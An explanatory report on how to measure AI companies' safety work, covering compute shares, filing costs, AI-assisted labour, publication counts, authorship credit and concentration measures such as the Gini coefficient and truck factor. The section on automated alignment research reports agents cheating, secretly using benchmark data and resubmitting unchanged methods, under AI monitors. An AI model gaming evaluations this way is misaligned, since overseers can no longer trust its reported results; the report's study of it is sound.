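In the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the share used for research driven by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Soni's Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic counted a project as capability when it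 advanced safety and capability equally. The company therefore called its figures conservative.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources, depending on the type of research, went toward "safety monitoring". The two percentages are shares of different totals, neither of which is the whole company's computing power, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work. A reader of the article could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic spends up to an eighth of all its computing power on monitoring its models.

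If the larger total includes the agent-driven research, the two figures can also be used to estimate the safety share of the rest. Suppose agents drove a quarter of the computing power used for research. Their safety work would then be 3% of the total (12% of a quarter). That leaves another 3% of the total for safety work in the remaining three quarters, which is a safety share of 4%. By this measure, the research that people drove was less focused on safety. One likely reason is that it includes the biggest training runs, which use enormous amounts of computing power for a single purpose.

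Big training runs also make a single week a poor sample. If a company's research uses 100 units of computing power in a week, 6 of them for safety, the safety share is 6%. When a training run that was using 40 of those units finishes and the next has not started, the share rises to 10%, although safety researchers are doing the same work as before. An average over a quarter would be much harder to distort, by accident or on purpose.

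The share of computing power used for safety work is also different from the share of effort. Anthropic notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher can spend a week working out why a model lied and use very little computing power. A company could raise the figure by running the same evaluation ten times.

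*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more demanding version of this measurement. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips, with its owner, the type of chip, the time and, for research, the code and data. Each company would convert different chips into a common unit, use both AI and people to sort the jobs, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects, picked at random from those it had classed as not advancing capability, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

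Dean and Larsen's rule for mixed work is stricter than Anthropic's. They count a job as capability work if it improves capability at all, even when it also improves safety. A company's research might be 4% pure safety work, 2% work that is mainly for safety but helps capability a little, 5% work that serves both equally, and 89% capability work. Anthropic's rule would count 6% of this as safety work, Dean and Larsen's would count 4%, and a rule that credited everything useful to safety would count 11%.

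The total used to calculate the safety share matters just as much. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company's disclosure, research that does not advance capability uses 4% of all computing power, and research that does uses 64%. The 4% is about 6% of the computing power used for research, similar to Anthropic's figure. Another 4% of all computing power runs the classifiers that check customers' use of the models for abuse. This is plainly safety work, but a share of research computing would probably exclude it. Including it would double the safety share of all computing power from 4% to 8%.

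Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the line between capability and other research is hard to draw, and they think their basic method would fail against a company determined to mislead. They believe stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut its capability research by more than half, which is what they designed the system for, but it would be of little use for telling whether safety research took 4% or 6%.

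No outside auditor had checked Anthropic's figures when the company published them. It plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such metrics.

### What the securities filing says about computing costs

Anthropic's prospectus gives investors much more detail about the cost of computing, though not by purpose. The version that became public in October 2026 shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how that money was divided:

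| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The total and the cost of serving customers come from the filing. The other two rows are Tom's Hardware's estimates. Anthropic treats computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides to divide it. Its main cost categories are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research would fall mostly under research and development, together with the training of new models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic did not state its spending on safety research in the September draft, but warned that safety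 competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Applying the July figure of 6% to the $5.93 billion in the filing gives about $356 million for the half-year, or 4% of the company's whole computing bill. This is a rough guess, since it assumes that one week in July was typical of the six months before it. The $5.93 billion also includes internal uses of Claude unrelated to AI research, such as help for the sales staff, and leaves out any safety checks whose cost Anthropic counts as part of serving customers.

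Spending on safety research can grow rapidly even if its share of the budget stays constant. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If safety research had kept a steady 6% of a research budget growing at that pace, its funding would have quadrupled every year. The budget for making models more capable would also have quadrupled. Whether safety research is keeping up depends on whether the problems grow with the models or more slowly, which can't be determined from either the share or the amount spent.

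### Hours when AI does much of the work

An hour of an engineer's time no longer corresponds to a consistent amount of work. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the October filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Engineers now spend more of their time directing Claude and reviewing its output. Claude also runs experiments and automates evaluations and safety audits, so the change directly affects safety work.

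Suppose AI agents allow the invented company's 60 part-time engineers to do the same safety work in 5% of their time instead of 25%. Their contribution falls from 15 FTE to 3, and the company's safety share drops from 5.5% to 4.3%, although the company is as safe as before. If the engineers instead keep spending 25% of their time on safety and do five times as much work, the share does not change. An hours count would be misleading in both cases.

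Output logs are no better. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may use different definitions, but engineers are unlikely to have become over five times as useful in three months. Credit for AI-written code causes the same problem when measuring how unevenly people contribute.

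Staff report a smaller number. In a poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, which The Next Web also reports, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubts that such estimates measure how much faster research goes. It estimates that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double the overall pace of AI progress, while Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times what it was observing.

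In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but the records showed that they had been 19% slower with it. Tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is of historical interest, but the gap between the programmers' estimate and the records is still a reason to be wary of polls that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

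With its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic tries to measure the work itself. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. According to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, AI at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", does most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, under a person's supervision. Claude led 26% of the measured research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, AI did at least large chunks under close human direction. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

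Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and Business Today notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% also isn't a share of labour, because a task that Claude leads still takes up a supervisor's time and may be much shorter or longer than one it doesn't lead. The figure doesn't show how much of the work that Claude led was for safety, either. The 12% comes closest, but it describes computing power in July rather than tasks in August.

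Another option is to count agents. According to Soni, about 30,000 were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the prospectus figure cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is between five and six agents per employee, including employees in sales and finance. But a person can start ten agents on the same problem and discard nine of the results, so agent-hours are an even poorer measure of work done than human hours.

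The work of people and agents can at least be compared in money. Rai reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude has been worth more each month since April than the company's personnel expenses, and that this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The comparison values Claude at customer prices, which may be well above Anthropic's own costs, and leaves out the shares that employees receive as part of their pay. After correcting for both, a company could add up the cost of the staff, agents and chips it devotes to safety. Anthropic has not published such a total.

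### Automated research on ten alignment failures

AI agents have already done safety research that would once have been counted in hours of human work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and obedience to jailbreaks. The faulty models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters each.

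For each fault, a group of agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. They shared their results and could build on one another's code. The rules prohibited them from using test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and separate AI monitors checked the code before it ran.

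The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases and training raised this to 70%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the scores from the three to five benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean. Because this multiplies the scores together, a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

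The agents reduced all ten faults. The top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored close to the released model on the ten faults, though these scores don't measure alignment in general.

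Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in the field and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The contest was uneven, as the paper says. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could test and revise theirs. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, once someone has defined the problem and built a way to measure success, agents can search through possible fixes on a scale that people cannot match.

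The byline lists three people. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was on its fellowship programme and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley. A count of Anthropic's permanent staff might therefore include only one of them. The three designed the experiment and wrote the rules. Other researchers, many of them outside the company, had made the benchmarks and published the studies that the agents read. The agents came up with the methods, wrote the code and ran the training.

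The agents' work can be converted into almost any number of human hours, depending on the method. Fifty agents (five for each fault) working for up to 48 hours make at most 2,400 agent-hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. At the paper's estimate of about $4 per agent-hour, that costs at most $9,600, excluding the chips used for training. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so the same money would buy 64 hours of their time. It would be better to report staff hours and the agents' computing costs side by side than to add them together at an invented rate.

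Some human work remains that neither figure measures well. The ten faults suited automation because benchmarks for them already existed. Much of alignment research has no such test, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on these vaguer problems agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then be confident in a model it had failed to align. Even with clear benchmarks, 2.4% of the 1,601 agent records that Chen and colleagues monitored contained cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data or resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Reading all the records at half an hour each would take one person about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. A company will report fewer hours of safety work whether it skips this reading or finds a reliable way to automate it.

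## Counting published research

Anyone can read a company's published research, unlike its staff lists and computing logs. To count it, a researcher collects what the company published in a given period, classifies each item as safety research or something else, divides the number of safety items by the total, and repeats the calculation for later periods. A company with 30 safety papers among 120 has a published safety share of 25%.

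One person can now sort thousands of papers with the help of a language model. The count of safety papers depends mainly on choices that person makes beforehand, such as which websites or conferences to search, what to call safety, and which institution to credit when a paper has authors from several.

### Finke's analysis of three companies

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) applied the method to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Google Gemini model read each title and estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to 0 or 1, so an item rated 60% likely to be about safety counted as safety and one rated 40% did not.

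Yearly percentages would fluctuate a lot with so few posts, so Finke fitted a separate trend for each company, made of connected straight segments. The trend estimates the probability that something published on a given date was about safety.

The safety share of Anthropic's published research fell clearly over time. OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly, though much of DeepMind's output was about applications and experimental capabilities. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as "the safety company" came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI. But the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly overlapped, so some of the difference could be chance.

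Finke also warned that the items are not comparable. A paper in DeepMind's index differs from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts.

Readers found a bigger problem with the Anthropic result. Finke's program had not searched the separate blog where the company publishes much of its alignment research. One reader listed 15 missing posts and said there were many more. If half of the 86 Anthropic posts were about safety, adding 15 safety posts would raise the share to 57%. Several of the missing posts date from 2025, so leaving them out lowers the safety share most in recent years and might explain some or all of the decline. Finke accepted the point and planned a new version.

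Another reader objected to the total because DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it divides its work on Gemini. All three companies also don't publish most of their research on making language models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that frontier companies rarely share them at all.

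### How secrecy changes the safety share

The second objection, which applies to every count of company papers, is that a company may publish its safety research at a different rate from its other research. Suppose a company completes 100 research projects in a year, 10 of them on safety. It publishes 5 of the safety projects and 9 of the other 90. Its published safety share is 5 out of 14, or 36%, when the real share is 10%. The next year it does the same work and again publishes 5 safety projects but, worried about competitors, only 3 others. The published share rises to 5 out of 8, or 63%.

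The general rule is easiest to write as a ratio of safety projects to other projects:

Published ratio = true ratio × (publication rate for safety ÷ publication rate for other research)

In the first year, the published ratio is 10:90 multiplied by 50% ÷ 10%, or 5:9. Outsiders see only this ratio. To calculate the true one, they would need both publication rates, which companies do not release.

Companies have probably become more secretive. *On closed door AI safety research*, a 2025 post, cites a Financial Times report from that April that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. In June 2026, The Information reported that frontier companies were moving to publish less of their AI research.

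Companies hold back safety research too. The 2025 post cites Calvin French-Owen, formerly of OpenAI, who wrote that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish, but teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. According to the post, ordinary reasons like this probably explain most unpublished safety work.

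Some safety research is also commercially valuable. A reader of the post gave the example of scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to judge. Better supervision can make a model more capable as well as safer, so a company may not want competitors to have it.

These accounts are mostly anonymous and don't show how often either kind of research is published. But companies have a stronger commercial reason to withhold a better training method than to withhold a study of deception, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published language-model research than of all their language-model research.

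### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a much larger count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. It covers research from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT" in titles and abstracts. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

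The initial set contained 9,439 papers on generative AI. "Safety and reliability" research covers identifying or reducing harm from AI and making models safer or more reliable, before and after release. A keyword search removed roughly half the papers. A language model then checked the rest, leaving 1,178, or 12.5% of the original total.

Many papers had authors from more than one institution, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. After this adjustment, safety and reliability made up 255 of 1,527 company papers (16.7%) and 438 of 3,578 university papers (12.2%).

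Safety could make up a larger share of published research at companies than at universities simply because companies keep more of their other work secret. A university researcher with a better training method usually wants to publish it, whereas a company may want to keep it secret. The gap therefore doesn't show that companies care more about safety than universities do.

Company papers mostly covered alignment and testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came largely from universities. Only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk in everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

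Counting citations gives more weight to influential papers and makes the companies look much stronger. They averaged 78 citations per generative AI paper, against 22 for the universities. But a single missing paper can greatly change a citation total. The dataset lacks the main version of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

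*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It included only technical research on developing models unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Delaney and colleagues issued a correction because an error in their code had excluded relevant papers from the first version. Strauss and colleagues reused part of the collection.

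The corrected list was still incomplete. One reader, commenting on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a post about the study, estimated that the list missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. According to a reply, most of the missing papers had neither a suitable keyword in the title nor a link from the company's website. The study also relied on each company's own definition of a paper, so it included some of Anthropic's short research updates but might have excluded similar posts from DeepMind.

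### Conference papers from 2019 to 2026

Counting conference papers avoids some of these problems, because independent reviewers decide what to accept and every accepted paper appears in one public list. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post, covers all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A DeepSeek language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

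| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS. This probably makes little difference to the share, because the three conferences had similar shares overall.

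The project then searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a connection to at least one of them. In 2026, there was a connection in 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available (16%). The number of papers with no known connection rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the growth.

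This suggests that most new safety papers come from researchers outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The 2019 percentage is uncertain because one paper changes it by 11 points, but even 3 out of 9 would have been twice the 2026 proportion.

The number of connected papers is a lower bound. The search covered affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The project estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. If the 150 papers are 90% of the true number, the total is about 167, or 17.5%, and the decline is almost as steep. An organisation missing from the list is a more serious problem, because the search would miss all of its papers. New safety groups have appeared since 2019, and leaving them off the list would exaggerate the decline.

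The finding also provides little evidence of how companies divide safety work among their staff. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as whole organisations, so a paper by a DeepMind engineer outside any safety team counts as connected. A paper by a professor with a grant from a listed funder also counts. The growth outside the list shows that many people without an obvious safety employer now publish on safety, but it doesn't show that engineers on product teams are doing more safety work.

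### What the classifier counts as safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found almost the same growth in 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the three-conference count. This agreement is limited confirmation, because both studies covered ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and used DeepSeek models with similar definitions.

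Silva checked the labels with a model from another family. The two models' labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep the paper as safety or ethics research, and for 85% on whether safety or ethics was one of its main aims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.89 for the first decision but only 0.46 for the second. One of the researchers then reviewed 131 labels that differed between the models and chose the original label in 96 cases.

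The definition matters more than these errors. Silva put most research on discrimination and privacy under ethics, following the narrow meaning of safety in frontier companies' own policies. A broader definition of safety work would include much of it. Adding Silva's ethics papers to the safety papers changes both the level and the growth:

| What counts as safety | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Growth in share |
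|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers only | 0.5% | 6.4% | About 13-fold |
| Safety and ethics papers | 5.1% | 12.4% | About 2.4-fold |

Silva used the narrow definition to criticise it. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and Silva argues that the field treats harm to Black people as bias rather than as a safety problem.

Assigning each paper to one class also hides overlap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research (2025)* compared the numbers of safety and ethics keywords in each of 6,442 papers and found that 609, or 9.5%, contained both. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, defines safety even more broadly. Its definition, in *ETO's How we define AI safety tools*, covers any research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. By this definition, *ETO's AI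 safety* page counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. That is five times the total in the three-conference count, though ETO also searches far more publications.

Classifying papers by their authors' motives instead of their content creates another bias. A reader of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier catalogue of safety research, suggested that the database might favour known safety organisations. That would be an example of the "safety by association" that Ren and colleagues described.

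### Who gets the credit for a paper

Researchers at companies often write papers with people elsewhere, and there are several reasonable ways to credit them. Suppose a company has authors on three safety papers:

| Paper | Authors from the company | First author | Any affiliation | First author's employer | Divided by author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | Company | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 of 10 | University | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
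| C | 1 of 5 | Company | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |

The same three papers count as 3, 2 or 1.4, depending on the counting rule. The conference project gave primary credit for each paper to the organisation that appeared to have led it, and under this rule Google DeepMind had 42 safety papers. Counting every paper with any DeepMind affiliation gave 107.

The ranking also changes with the counting method. By primary credit, DeepMind came third, behind MATS (48 papers), a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, and Mila (46), a research institute in Montreal. By any affiliation, the companies moved ahead, with OpenAI on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51. Part of the difference arises because the classifier applied stricter rules to companies. A company received primary credit only if its authors led the paper, but Mila could receive it for papers its members had just co-written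 or mentored, and fellowship programmes could receive it for an acknowledgement alone.

Joint papers between companies and universities are usually led by the university. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) found this in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, which examined 20,549 articles from two other AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Companies' share of papers therefore tends to be larger when papers are counted by any author's affiliation than when they are counted by the first author's.

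No counting rule measures how much work each person did. A company researcher listed eighth may have supplied the idea and supervised the project, or may only have read a draft. Counting any affiliation is useful for finding how many papers a company had some part in, and counting primary credit is useful for finding how many it led. Dividing credit by author is the best of the three for adding up totals across institutions without counting a paper twice, but it gives the person who did most of the experiments the same credit as the person who read a draft.

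The same counting rule has to apply to both the safety papers and the total. Dividing DeepMind's 107 safety papers by the total number of papers it led would produce a much higher share than using one rule for both.

### Safety work that produces no papers

Much of the work that protects users from a released model hardly appears in the research literature. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. Among 2,182 safety papers, Silva found 761 on interpretability, but only 18 on monitoring and 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Fewer than 1% of the 2,182 papers drew on evidence from systems in use. Yet frontier companies run classifiers and monitoring all the time, and test for dangerous capabilities before major releases.

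Companies publish some of these evaluations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their count. Including them would help only a little, since a card describing months of tests by dozens of people would count as one item, the same as a short blog post. Companies never publish many other tests, including those they run on models they decide not to release.

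Secrecy about safety work can be justified because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, publishing the details of a defence may help people get around it. For example, an engineer who improves a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons may have excellent evidence that it works but good reason not to publish the details.

Publication also depends on a person's job. A researcher on a safety team may need papers to build a career, but an engineer on a product team rarely gets time to write one. If the engineer finds and fixes a dangerous fault, the work probably ends up in the company's code and incident records. A count of papers will therefore miss embedded safety work more often than the work of dedicated research teams, even at a company that publishes every safety paper its staff write.

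## Measuring how concentrated contributions are

Code and incident records usually name the person who made each change, whatever their team, so someone with access to a company's records could find out whether a few people or many do its safety work. If three people do most of it, the company has a problem when they leave. If a company claims that safety is everyone's job, its records should show a large part of its staff doing safety work.

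### From records to shares

To measure concentration, an analyst first chooses a unit of contribution, such as a code change, a code review, an evaluation or a bug fix. The analyst then decides which units count as safety work, which raises the boundary problem again, and credits each unit to a person. Two engineers who wrote a change together could each get credit for one contribution or for half of one. Finally, the analyst calculates each person's share of the total and summarises the shares in one or two numbers.

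The simplest measure is the share of work done by the top *k* people, such as the share of all changes made by the 15 most active engineers. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the work is divided within the top 15 or among everyone else.

The Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution. The horizontal axis gives the fraction of people, counted from those with the fewest contributions to those with the most, and the vertical axis gives the fraction of all contributions those people made. If everyone contributed equally, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the contributions, the further the curve falls below the diagonal.

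The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. With people numbered from the lowest contributor (*x*₁) to the highest (*xₙ*), the formula is:

Gini = 2 × (1 × *x*₁ + 2 × *x*₂ + … + *n* × *xₙ*) ÷ (*n* × total) − (*n* + 1) ÷ *n*

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

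*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²

*H* is also the chance that two contributions picked at random come from the same person, if the first pick goes back into the pool before the second. The effective number of contributors is 1 ÷ *H*. If four people each do a quarter of the work, *H* is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the effective number is 4.

### An example with ten people

Ten people make 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 safety contributions, which add up to 100. The top two made 60% of them. On the Lorenz curve, the less active half of the group made 15%. The other measures are:

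- Gini: 2 × 815 ÷ (10 × 100) − 11 ÷ 10 = 0.53
- Herfindahl index: 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.10² + … + 0.01² = 0.228
- Effective number of contributors: 1 ÷ 0.228 = 4.4

So the work is about as concentrated as if four or five people had shared it equally.

Now suppose the same records cover ten more people who made no safety contributions at all.

| Measure | Ten people | Twenty people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top two | 60% | 60% |
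| Share of the top 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.53 | 0.765 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Effective number of contributors | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The Gini rises because it measures inequality across the whole group, and half of the group has now contributed nothing. The Lorenz curve runs flat along the bottom until the halfway point, and the old curve is compressed into the right-hand half. The Herfindahl index stays the same because it sums squared shares, and a share of zero adds nothing. The share of the top 10% changes because 10% of the group used to be one person and is now two.

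There is a general rule for adding people who contribute nothing:

New Gini = 1 − (old group size ÷ new group size) × (1 − old Gini)

Here the formula gives a Gini of 1 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.765. The effect is large at the invented company of 1,000 people, which has 40 full-time and 60 part-time safety workers. Measured by working time, the Gini is 0.33 among those 100 people and 0.93 among all 1,000, while the effective number is 69 in both cases. Depending on which Gini they quote, someone could use the same data to argue that the company shares out its safety work fairly evenly or that hardly anyone does any.

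Both would be right about the group they chose. A Gini coefficient across all staff is useful for testing a claim that safety is everyone's job. But a high figure is expected at a company that assigns safety work to a dedicated team, and it is not a sign of neglect.

The effective number is better for judging how many people the work depends on, but small contributors barely affect it. In the ten-person example, the six least active people made 20% of the contributions, but their squared shares add only 0.008 to the total of 0.228. If hundreds of engineers each did a little safety work alongside a busy core team, the effective number would mostly reflect the core team, so it helps to report the total number of contributors too.

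### The truck factor

Two people with equal shares may work on completely different things, so neither could take over from the other. The truck factor is meant to detect this. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough people who know it. The name comes from asking how many developers a truck would have to hit for that to happen.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate it from a project's change history in five steps:

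1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation, images and code from other projects.
2. Merge accounts that probably belong to one person because they share an email address or have names that differ by at most one character.
3. Trace who created, changed or renamed each file.
4. Score each person's authorship of each file, and use the scores to decide who its authors are.
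5. Remove the person who is an author of the most files, then the next, and so on until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

The score in step 4 is the degree of authorship:

Degree of authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

*FA* is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not. *DL* is the number of changes the person made to it, and *AC* is the number of changes everyone else made. Because of the logarithm, the first few changes by other people lower the score more than later ones. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. To count as an author, a person needs a score of at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

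Suppose three engineers have worked on a file that blocks dangerous requests:

| Engineer | Created the file | Own changes | Others' changes | Score | Share of top score | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 11 | 4.41 | 100% | Yes |
| B | No | 10 | 6 | 4.31 | 98% | Yes |
| C | No | 1 | 15 | 2.57 | 58% | No |

Engineer A ranks first for creating the file, despite making half as many changes as Engineer B. Engineer C gets no credit as an author, even if C's only change fixed the most dangerous fault in the file.

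The cut-off in step 5 can also make a big difference in a small project. Suppose one engineer is the only author of six files out of ten. Removing that engineer leaves four files with an author, which is fewer than half, so the truck factor is 1. If a colleague is also an author of one of the six, five files still have an author. That is exactly half, so the algorithm has to remove a second person, and the truck factor is 2.

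Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The truck factor was 1 in 45 projects (34%) and 2 in another 42 (31%). A quarter of the projects had a truck factor above 4. The highest was 57, for the Linux operating system.

They then asked the developers whether losing the people the algorithm had identified would put the project in trouble. Developers of 57 projects gave a clear answer. They agreed in 24 cases, partly agreed in 6 and disagreed in 27, mostly because they thought somebody else could take over. Two projects had already lost their only key author and survived, though one left some issues unresolved for a long time. Another had become almost inactive. Developers most often named documentation as the best protection. One said the project's key people were paid, so it would hire replacements. An AI company could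 do the same, but a new engineer would still need time to learn how a safeguard works.

A project's truck factor depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes from its users, and 2 without the recipes. A company's safety code could show a similar gap if hundreds of employees each add a few test questions to an evaluation that only two people know how to run.

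Changing the authorship formula may matter just as much. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) used a formula that considers how many lines a person added and how recently they worked on the file. It found a truck factor of 455 for Rails, a toolkit for building websites, compared with 9 in the 2016 study. For Linux it found 604 instead of 57, partly because the earlier study had left out the code for hardware devices. Both projects also grew between the studies, but the new formula is probably the main reason for the jump at Rails. A truck factor is therefore most useful for comparing projects, or one project at different times, with the same method.

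### Concentration in open-source software

Most measurements of concentration come from open-source software, where anyone can read the full history of changes. In the classic study, Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2000), in *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development*, examined the Apache web server, which at the time ran more than half of the websites in a large survey. Nearly 400 people had contributed code. How much came from the top 15 depended on what the researchers counted:

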